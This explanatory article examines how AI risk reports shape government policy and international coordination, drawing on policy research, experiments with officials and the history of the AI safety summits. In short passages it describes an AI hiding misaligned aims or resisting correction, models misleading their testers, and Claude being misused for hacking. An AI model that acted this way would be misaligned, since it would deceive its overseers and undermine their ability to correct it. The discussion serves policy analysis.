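# How analytical reports on AI risk influence government policy and international coordination

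## What AI risk reports are and what influence on policy means

AI risk reports describe how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Scientists, forecasters, government commissions, AI companies and campaign groups write them. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some also cover superintelligence, a possible later form of AI that would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Many of the writers hope governments will respond by funding research, passing a law or opening talks with a rival state.

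A report influences policy when it leads officials to do something they would otherwise have done later, differently or not at all. Much of what is called influence does not meet this standard. For instance, a minister may quote a report to defend a decision she made months earlier, or a law may follow a report that nobody involved in drafting the law had read.

### Five kinds of report

A scientific assessment is a report by a mandated expert panel that sums up what research shows and where researchers disagree. The main example for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A newer United Nations panel now does partly similar work. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the report's advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The report does not endorse any policy.

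Scenario forecasts are concrete stories of how events might unfold, with dates, backed by estimates of likelihood. The AI Futures Project published one, *AI 2027*, in 2025. Readers remember a story more easily than a survey of evidence, but they can also mistake one possible path for a prediction.

National security studies examine how AI affects the balance of power between states. The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and in its 2021 final report the commission warned that the country was unprepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. Such studies often treat falling behind other states as the main danger, so they can agree with a scientific assessment on most facts and still push governments toward opposite policies.

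Briefings for legislators turn evidence into choices that lawmakers can vote on. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came from a group of academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice when he vetoed an AI safety bill. Legislative committees also write their own reports. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of committee reports from US states, found that they often presented AI as both unavoidable and revolutionary, leaving government only the task of reducing its risks. The reports also described harms as happening to individuals, and tended to respond to algorithmic bias, for instance, by requiring risk assessments of models. This approach is poorly suited to warnings about a disaster that would strike a whole society at once.

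Technical and incident reports, written by AI laboratories and by organisations that test models (evaluators), record what a model did in a test or what went wrong in use. In November 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic described a hacking campaign in which, it concluded, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work. Such reports contain evidence that nobody else has, but the company that holds the evidence also sells the product. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop of specialists, describes strong commercial and geopolitical incentives for frontier developers to present their systems' risks conservatively.

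### Race dynamics and catastrophic risk

Most of these reports make one or both of two claims. One concerns race dynamics, the pressure on rival companies or states to sacrifice safety for speed because each fears the other will get ahead. Suppose two companies have each built a new model and want three more months to test it. If both wait, neither falls behind, but if only one waits, it loses customers to the other. Neither can see what the other is doing, so releasing now looks better to each company whatever its rival does, and both end up doing less testing than they wanted. The same reasoning applies to two states seeking a military advantage. It suggests that a rule binding both sides could leave both better off if each can check that the other obeys.

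Some evidence supports the commercial half of this argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, reports that researchers had for years predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and known how to mitigate them. Market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent them. This does not show that companies would take the same chances with a danger that threatened their own survival. The argument depends on what each side thinks it could lose, and if both believed that an untested model might ruin them too, releasing first would be much less appealing.

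The other claim is that AI could cause a catastrophe, a harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic. Some reports focus on deliberate misuse, such as help with building a biological weapon. Others focus on loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In the usual account, developers can specify what they want from a system only imperfectly, so training may leave it with aims that differ from theirs. People give the system access to money, computers and other machines because it is useful. If it can predict that people would correct its aims, it may hide them or resist correction. Each part of this account is open to dispute, and researchers differ widely on how likely the whole is. A race to develop AI increases the risk because it leaves less time for tests that could reveal such aims.

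The shortest statement of the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published in 2023. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) quotes it as a striking example of concern about longer-term risks. Leading AI scientists and executives signed the statement, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, mechanism or policy, which probably helped so many people to sign it but leaves officials who agree with it without guidance on what to do.

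### From a text to an international agreement

Several things have to happen between the publication of a report and a working agreement among states:

1. Awareness. Officials, or the staff who brief them, learn of the argument.
2. A place on the agenda. Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get officials' attention and others do not.
3. A worked-out option. Someone turns the worry into a measure specific enough to adopt, such as a duty to report tests of models above a certain size.
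4. A national decision. A government adopts the measure as a law, a budget line or a diplomatic position.
5. Willingness to negotiate. The government concludes that it would gain more from a deal with its rivals than from acting alone.
6. An agreement. The parties settle on terms, including verification, the means by which they check that the others are keeping it.
7. Compliance. The parties do what they promised, and go on doing it after elections and changes of leadership.

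A report can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates agenda setting, the second step, from adoption, the fourth, because many ideas compete on an agenda, and adoption happens only when officials select one and formally make it policy. Options can also exist that no government supports. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for treaties and recommends its own, a conditional AI safety treaty, so a lack of drafts is hardly holding negotiations back.

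If a report had a 70% chance of getting through each step it reached, its chance of getting through all seven would be about 8%. The real odds are unknown and surely differ between steps, and the steps do not always come in this order. Each step also involves different people. A journalist can create awareness, a committee lawyer is more likely to write the policy option, and compliance may depend on inspectors who have never heard of the report.

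### How research reaches officials

Political scientists and sociologists have spent half a century studying how research influences policy, mostly in fields far from AI. Carol Weiss, a Harvard sociologist who examined how research on US social programmes was used, was disappointed that most studies seemed to change nothing. Her 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, as summarised on AcaWiki, lists the conditions needed for a study to settle a decision directly. There must be a well-defined decision and people with the authority to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information, and someone must have identified what information is needed. The findings must be clear, well supported and relevant to the choice. They must arrive while officials are considering the issue, in a form they understand, and must not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss thought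 research rarely settled decisions this way, and was more likely to do so when they were narrow and low-level. A report on the chance of losing control of a future AI system would fail several of these conditions when it was published.

Scholars commonly distinguish three uses of research. Instrumental use means basing a specific decision on a finding, as when a legislator copies a reporting threshold from a report into a bill. Conceptual use means changing how people understand a problem. For example, an official who had thought of AI risk as biased hiring software might read an assessment and begin to ask who could switch a system off. Symbolic use means justifying a decision already made, as when a government cites a report to defend the expense of a new AI institute it has already settled on. A citation in a minister's speech could reflect any of the three.

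Weiss believed that conceptual use, which she called "enlightenment", was the most common kind. Conaway, who has spent her career connecting education research and policy, agrees that it is probably far more common than the instrumental use that people take as the norm. Ideas from many studies gradually become general knowledge, and officials draw on them without remembering where they came from. This partly worried Weiss, because bad generalisations spread in the same way as good ones, and newsworthy research can crowd out important research. A vivid scenario can shape how a ministry imagines the next five years, whether or not the scenario's dates were well founded.

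In her 1987 address *Evaluation for Decisions*, Weiss identified five channels through which research reaches policymakers: their own staff, official commissions, the mass media, interest groups, and "issue networks" of people with long experience of a subject. A commission's report appeals to politicians because its members have already fought out their disagreements. A newspaper story matters partly because a policymaker knows that everyone else has read it and will ask about it. Weiss observed that legislators were often more receptive to evidence from interest groups than from supposedly neutral researchers, because they understood what the groups wanted and expected the other side to point out the errors. If the same is true for AI, legislators may be more receptive to a finding from a campaign group with an obvious agenda than from the scientists who produced it.

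These channels have little effect when the timing is wrong. John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), whose argument DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis restate, describes three separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and the priorities of whoever holds office. Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet in a usually brief "window of opportunity". A focusing event, which is sudden and visible and draws officials' attention to a problem, can help open one. Attention moves on quickly and most windows close unused, so a solution generally has to be ready beforehand.

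The early AI summits show how quickly the politics of AI risk can change. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) compares two speeches by American vice presidents. At the British summit in 2023, Kamala Harris wanted to address the full spectrum of AI risk, including threats to humanity as a whole. At the Paris summit in 2025, J.D. Vance opened with "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and spoke about opportunity instead. The 2023 summit had commissioned the first International AI Safety Report, but by the time its 96 experts delivered it for the Paris summit, the American delegation had other priorities.

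Kingdon's account leaves open whose understanding of a problem officials will adopt. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) proposed that under uncertainty they often turn to an epistemic community, a network of experts whom governments consult. By Haas's definition, the members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging what counts as knowledge, and a policy project. Governments that do not understand an issue may not know where their own interests lie, and these experts can tell them. The experts can then spread the same view to several governments, which makes coordination easier. Officials often seek this help only after a crisis, though Haas noted that a scientific report that reaches the news can also prompt them to seek it.

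People who work on AI safety resemble such a community. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credits them with successes such as the growing number of national AI safety institutes and the recurring summits. It attributes these successes partly to their offer of measurable tests and practical measures that fit existing regulation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and co-authors, who observed the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found a close-knit group with outsized influence on policy, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that its members would come to think alike.

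The resemblance is weakest on shared standards of knowledge. Bommasani argues that AI has many ways of generating evidence, a few of synthesising it, and no real mechanism for forming a scientific consensus on policy. This matters because, as Haas pointed out, politics tends to decide an issue when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. Haas also cautioned that experts may shape the form of a policy, but the international distribution of power still strongly affects how far states follow their advice. One of the studies in the special issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas removed from politics, and few people would now describe frontier AI that way.

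*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) concluded that users, including governments, must see information as salient, credible and legitimate if they are to accept it. The study covered water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. Salient information is relevant to a choice the user faces at the time. Credible information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimate information comes from a process that the user considers fair and attentive to their values and concerns. An assessment that seriously lacks one of these qualities can fail even if it is strong in the other two. Parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions they were not asking. In the early years of the Intergovernmental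 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, participants from developing countries objected that it had too few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a later journal article on the same three qualities, concludes more cautiously that efforts that strengthen all three together are more likely to be effective.

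Strengthening all three is hard because improving one can weaken another. Cash and colleagues observed that involving decision-makers helps experts ask the right questions but can make the science look political, while isolating the experts protects their credibility but may leave them answering questions nobody has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a panel nominated by governments, which should help its legitimacy. It also stays out of policy disputes, which should help its credibility but makes it less useful to a minister choosing between two bills.

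*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the same tension in its discussion of an IPCC for AI. It favors the idea of one body that combines many independent risk models. But it also notes that the IPCC's reliance on consensus exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates, and that its reports tended to understate the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. An AI body would face similar pressure from developers and rival states. Limiting their involvement would protect its estimates, but much of its legitimacy would come from their participation.

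## How influence is measured and what experiments with policymakers show

To show that a report influenced a policy, researchers have to estimate what officials would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. An experimenter with access to hundreds of officials can give information to some of them at random and compare them with the rest. A single law or treaty has no comparison group, so researchers have to infer influence from evidence such as citations, drafts and people's memories.

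### Why influence is hard to show

A report and a policy often have the same cause. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022, for instance, prompted researchers to write reports on AI and legislators to write bills about it. A bill may therefore resemble a report only because legislators and researchers reacted similarly to the same event. A policy can also lead to a report, as when a government that has already decided to regulate asks experts to work out the details.

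Authors have reasons to overstate their influence on policy. Funders of policy research want results, so a think tank that can name a law it shaped will probably raise money more easily than one whose good work nobody used. Authors can also overstate their influence honestly, because someone who briefed a ministry remembers that meeting but may not know about the dozen others the ministry held on the same subject.

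Officials could answer some of these questions, but they rarely say what influenced their decisions. Much of the advice they receive is confidential, and a minister gains little by admitting that an idea came from someone else. Many officials do not know what influenced them because, as Weiss observed, they absorb ideas without remembering the source. When an official does credit a report in public, the use may be only symbolic.

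### Methods of attribution

The easiest method is to count how often policy documents cite a report. It works across thousands of documents, but a citation shows only that someone in the drafting office knew of the report, not that the report shaped the decision. Counting also misses private briefings, and it favours documents with footnotes, such as committee reports, over statutes, which seldom cite research.

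Comparing the wording of a report and a policy gives more specific evidence of influence. If a bill shares an odd phrase with an earlier report, the drafter probably copied it, and a shared mistake is even stronger evidence. Shared ordinary phrases are much weaker evidence. For example, a report and a bill may define a frontier model by the same amount of computing power because both took the figure from an earlier executive order. Comparing wording also fails to detect conceptual use, which may leave no shared words.

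Timing can rule out influence more reliably than it can establish it. A report did not cause a clause that appeared in a draft before the authors had shown the report to anyone. But a law that soon follows a report is only weak evidence of influence. California's frontier AI law followed the state's expert report within months in 2025, but legislators were already working on the subject. Experienced authors also try to publish just before a decision, so a short gap may only reflect good planning.

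Interviews can uncover private briefings and abandoned drafts, but they depend on memory and candour. If interviewers begin by naming the report, officials may credit it out of politeness. Interviewers get better evidence by asking officials to reconstruct the decision and waiting to see whether they mention the report. People who thought a report was irrelevant also have little reason to agree to an interview, which can bias the sample.

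Organisations draw on all these kinds of evidence when they describe their own impact, and the people who select the evidence have the most to gain from it. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) is a fairly restrained example. GovAI, a London research organisation, spent $11.9 million in 2025 on studying AI governance and training people to work in it. The report lists papers, events, secondments to a British ministry and to the OECD, and a growing number of requests for advice from companies and governments, but it doesn't identify any policy that GovAI's research changed. It gives the number of people on its three-month fellowships as 81 in one place and 74 in another.

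Most of these figures measure activity rather than influence as defined here. About 60% of former fellows held longer-term jobs in AI governance a year after finishing, according to GovAI. But the organisation received 18,000 applications in 2025, so it can choose people who were likely to have such careers anyway. The most promising evidence of influence is that its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. That role gave him the opportunity to shape the text. To find out what difference he made, a researcher would have to compare successive drafts and consider what the code would have contained under another vice-chair, who might have come from the same circle of experts. GovAI may also have more influence than it can document, because confidential advice leaves few public traces.

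### A process-tracing example

Process tracing is a way of weighing such traces in a single case. The researcher states a causal claim and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The ratio of the two probabilities determines how far the evidence should move the researcher's belief. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

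Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a report caused a clause in a law. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. She then finds that an official who worked on the law has publicly credited the report. She judges that such a statement would be 40% likely if the report had caused the clause and 5% likely if it had not. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these likelihoods, 8, gives about 3.4, or a probability of about 77%.

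Suppose she had found only that a political leader once remarked that he had read the report. Leaders read or skim many reports that people around them are discussing, so she judges the remark 50% likely if the report caused the clause and 35% likely if it did not. The ratio is only about 1.4, so her belief rises from 30% to about 38%.

| Evidence | Likelihood if the report caused the clause | Likelihood if it did not | Belief afterwards, starting from 30% |
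|---|---|---|---|
| An official credits the report | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| A leader says he read the report | 50% | 35% | 38% |
| No official credits the report | 60% | 95% | 21% |

The third row follows from the first. Because officials rarely explain themselves, their silence is only weak evidence against influence.

All the inputs are judgments, and changing them can change the result substantially. If officials in this government credit outside experts freely, the statement might be 20% likely even without influence, and the researcher's belief would rise only to 46%. If she started from 10% instead of 30% and kept the original assumptions about the statement, her belief would rise to 47%. She can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if they are independent. Five newspaper articles that repeat one adviser's story, for example, should count as one piece of evidence.

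The method is still useful because people who use it have to consider the second probability. For example, Vice President J.D. Vance's remark that he had read *AI 2027* is strong evidence of influence only if he was unlikely to have read it without being influenced by it.

### Experiments with officials

Experiments avoid much of the guesswork in measuring influence. The best evidence that research can change what a government does comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers worked with a non-partisan association of municipal governments, which gave them direct access to mayors.

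The larger experiment took place at the association's 2016 convention for incoming mayors. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor presented trials showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, displayed a sample letter and handed out a short brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such letters.

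Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. Attending raised the probability that a municipality used the letters by 10.3 percentage points, compared with about 32% in the control group. Because mayors who chose to attend may already have been more interested in tax reform, the researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the others. The difference was only about four points, which they scaled up to 10.3 on the assumption that the invitation affected only mayors who attended. The standard error on the 10.3 points was 5.3, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21, so an effect is likely but its size is very uncertain.

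The finding is more credible because tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to exaggerate, gave almost the same answers. They too had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, so information had apparently spread from the mayor to the staff. However, Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation from the same hosts would have worked just as well without any research behind it.

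Their smaller experiment tested whether officials want evidence and believe it. The 764 participants, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then learn the result of a real study by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs.

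A mayor may accept evidence and still not act on it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a small change to a letter or email, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. Conditions strongly favoured adoption because the changes were cheap, the evidence came from the city's own residents, and the staff had helped design the trials.

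Cities adopted the tested change after 27% of the 73 trials. They adopted 25% of the changes that had no effect or a harmful one, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those with a clear benefit. Experts surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues had predicted 47% for the last group. The sample is too small to show that evidence was irrelevant. Adoption was 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects and 38% for the third with the largest, a difference that may or may not be due to chance.

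Adoption depended far more on whether the trial had modified a message the city was already sending. Cities adopted 14 of 21 changes to existing messages (67%) but only 6 of 52 new messages (12%). The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, and it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to organisational inertia. An existing letter goes out every month anyway, so a better version only has to replace the old text, whereas somebody has to decide to send a new letter again. When asked what would most help them adopt successful changes, city staff ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

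*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) examines how well officials interpret the evidence they see. Its experiments involved 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. About a fifth were policymakers from government agencies, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw hypothetical results from new studies, and then assigned probabilities again.

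The researchers compared the answers with Bayes' rule, which in this setting takes the form:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

Here k, the weight given to the study, equals the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 3 percentage points and a study finds 5. If the belief and the study's result are equally uncertain, k is one half and the new estimate should be 4. If the study's result has three times the variance of the belief, k is one quarter and the new estimate should be 3.5.

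Participants departed from this rule in two ways. They changed their estimates more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse, and they gave too little weight to how uncertain a result was. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would, with a 95% range 31% narrower. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between policymakers and researchers, but policymakers started with higher expectations and more certainty, despite knowing less about the programmes.

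In the Brazilian experiment, Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured good news, though some of their estimates were imprecise. But officials again paid too little attention to uncertainty. They gave a large Colombian study about 1.8 times the relative weight of a small Jamaican one, when the difference in sample size would have justified about 10.9 times. Reporting sample sizes instead of confidence intervals may partly help, since people in Vivalt and Coville's experiments responded better to precision when they saw results presented that way.

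### Experiments on AI and AI risk

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes the only large experiment with elected officials that concerns AI. In late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some legislators received a story, for example about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, so stories worked at least as well as expert information.

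Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, which shows awareness, the first step toward policy. The experiment did not measure bills or votes, so it is better evidence of who pays attention than of what changes policy. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that engagement was higher among legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws and among those in well-staffed legislatures. In both parties, framing AI as an ethical issue drew as much engagement as framing it as an economic one.

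That last result may no longer hold, since an email that interested both parties in 2021 might now please one and annoy the other. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a later study by Schiff that includes a survey of 129 state legislators, describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan but asks whether later developments will divide the parties.

Most experiments on messages about catastrophic AI risk have tested the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems such as bias and misinformation. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a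 control group read none.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was of borderline statistical significance, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The study is some evidence that warnings about extinction do not reduce ordinary readers' concern about other harms. The two subjects could still compete for time in a legislature, which has limited hours for AI bills.

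People can also come to feel that a risk is close without changing their views on policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised AI-generated scenarios on Americans, including some about cuts to science funding. On an index of how close that issue felt, people who received a personalised scenario scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than those who received a placebo. On an index of attitudes to science funding, the difference was 0.09, small enough to be chance. If the same holds for AI, a vivid scenario could make readers feel that a disaster is near but barely change their policy preferences.

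A much longer exposure seems to move opinions more, though the evidence is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience at Harvard before and after an event of about an hour. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superhuman AI would threaten humanity with extinction, and Kestin raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean is a better guide because the median's rise partly reflects the wide answer categories.

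How people changed their estimates depended on what they already knew. Nine of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. Newcomers also became considerably more confident in their estimates after a single event.

These results should be treated with caution. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study, there was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees were already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Even in an anonymous poll, some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Policy views also had little room to change, since 93% agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

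Two other studies fit the pattern that well-informed people change their views little. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for their opinions before and after they read texts on AI safety. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the reading had any effect. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Although the organisers supplied data on 35 past innovations and the participants discussed the question at length, their final estimates stayed close to their initial ones (R² = 0.9). The final estimates averaged 34%, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. The participants may have had good reasons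 for their initial views, but the result suggests that a new report will have less effect on officials who already follow AI closely. There are far more of these officials in late 2026 than there were in 2021.

War games might change minds more than texts do, because players experience the pressure of a race for themselves. *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about AI development, is the best-documented example. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions, at least 39 of which included someone with expert knowledge. The organisers recruited groups by word of mouth, largely from circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. In at least 25 sessions, most players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. The behaviour of such players is weak evidence of how a sceptical minister would respond to the game.

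None of these studies randomly assigned officials to read a report on catastrophic AI risk and then followed what they did in office. Such an experiment is feasible with state legislators or ministry staff, and it would be more informative than another survey of the public. Reports may not influence officials mainly through public opinion. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff's dissertation on American AI policy, found that the public did not appear to play a key role in setting the agenda, despite frequent calls for it to do so.

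### From tax letters to catastrophic risks

Evidence-based policy requires evidence, the ability to interpret it, and the willingness and capacity to act on it, according to a World Bank (2025) presentation by Vivalt. Each of these requirements is harder to meet for catastrophic AI risk than for tax letters.

The Brazilian mayors learned about a measure that researchers had tested repeatedly, including in Latin America, but nobody can run a trial on the loss of control of an AI system. The lack of trials may matter to officials as well as to scientists. Nakajima (2021) found that state and local education officials in the United States preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, and neither kind can exist for a global risk without precedent. The demand for local evidence may vary, though, since the Brazilian officials showed no preference for studies from developing countries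 over American ones.

Expert estimates are also harder to interpret than measured effects. People who pay too little attention to the uncertainty around a measured effect will probably do no better with a forecast that ranges from 11% to 61%. The tendency to favour good news could also lead officials to discount warnings, but this is more speculative because Vivalt and Coville tested news about whether programmes worked. An official who already wants to regulate AI may also see an alarming report as good news.

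The largest difference between these experiments and AI policy is probably in officials' willingness and capacity to act. A mayor can order reminder letters on her own authority, at little cost, without offending any powerful group, and can see within a year or so whether revenue has risen. Rules for frontier AI impose costs on rich companies and may need the agreement of a legislature or of rival states. If they prevent a disaster, nobody will see that they did. None of the experiments with officials included a rival who might gain from one side's restraint. Laboratory games on cooperation do include such rivals, but the players are usually students or members of the public.

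Inertia should be at least as strong in a national ministry as in a city department. If so, a report that proposes adding an AI test to an existing licensing system has better prospects than one that proposes a new agency, even if the case for the agency is stronger. The American results also suggest that a persuasive report will achieve little unless someone senior makes the subject a priority. The Brazilian finding probably carries over less well, because the mayors heard the research in person from an association they already trusted, while most AI risk reports reach officials as one document among many.

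Reports on AI risk could have a larger effect on leaders than the experiments found among mayors, because a possible catastrophe can hold a leader's attention in a way that tax letters cannot, and leaders will sometimes make large sacrifices to avoid one. Far fewer people also make the decisions on frontier AI. The experiments estimate average effects across hundreds of officials, so they are little help in predicting whether a report will persuade one particular president or national security adviser. To study that, researchers have to return to individual cases and accept weaker evidence.

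## How intergovernmental scientific assessments are written and used

The influence of a scientific assessment is easier to look for than that of most AI risk reports, because governments publicly request the assessment, nominate some of the people who work on it and hold a meeting where the experts present it. Anyone can then compare the findings with what the governments agreed. AI has two such assessments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a British summit in 2023, and a United Nations panel published its first report in July 2026.

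### From open statements to the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory agreed. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded that his government was looking at the question very carefully. In early June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

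The timing suggests that the statement influenced him, but he had other reasons to act. In April his government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, and a week before the statement he had discussed existential threats with the heads of the same three companies. His speech on 26 October is better evidence, because in it he quoted the statement and proposed a global expert panel, inspired by the IPCC, to report on the state of AI science. Even this could be partly symbolic use, since he had already called a summit and had good reason to quote a statement with impressive signatories.

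The British government published its own papers on the risks of frontier AI at about the same time, explaining how misuse or loss of control might come about. One paper concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, but noted that many experts thought such a threat very unlikely.

At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The governments also asked for a report on the science, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of that year's open statements, became its chair. A shared report was one of the easiest things for them to agree on, because it didn't commit any of them to a rule.

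### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The Bletchley mandate was to produce evidence for decisions about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they did this for the second edition. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to the government-nominated advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, civil-society groups and companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition.

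The writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to accept, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. A government can therefore object to a paragraph but cannot remove it. The report also stays out of policy disputes, which helps it keep the support of governments with opposite policies.

An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. A yearly schedule proved too slow, so shorter "Key Updates" were added between editions. In the foreword to the first update, published in October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that significant changes in AI can happen within months or even weeks. That update covered new training techniques and early laboratory evidence of models misleading the people who test them.

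The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope. The first edition discussed bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, while the second covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It also adds scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The narrower scope probably makes the report more useful to officials who work on frontier AI, but may make it less useful to governments with other priorities. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

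The United States is not on the 2026 edition's list of countries that nominated advisers, although an American official served on the panel for the first edition. Its absence did not stop publication, since no government has a veto, but it does make American officials less likely to treat the findings as their own.

### How the UN created its panel

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre notes. Member states committed to the idea in September 2024. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, setting the panel's terms.

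The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must write a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It presents the yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others that the resolution also created.

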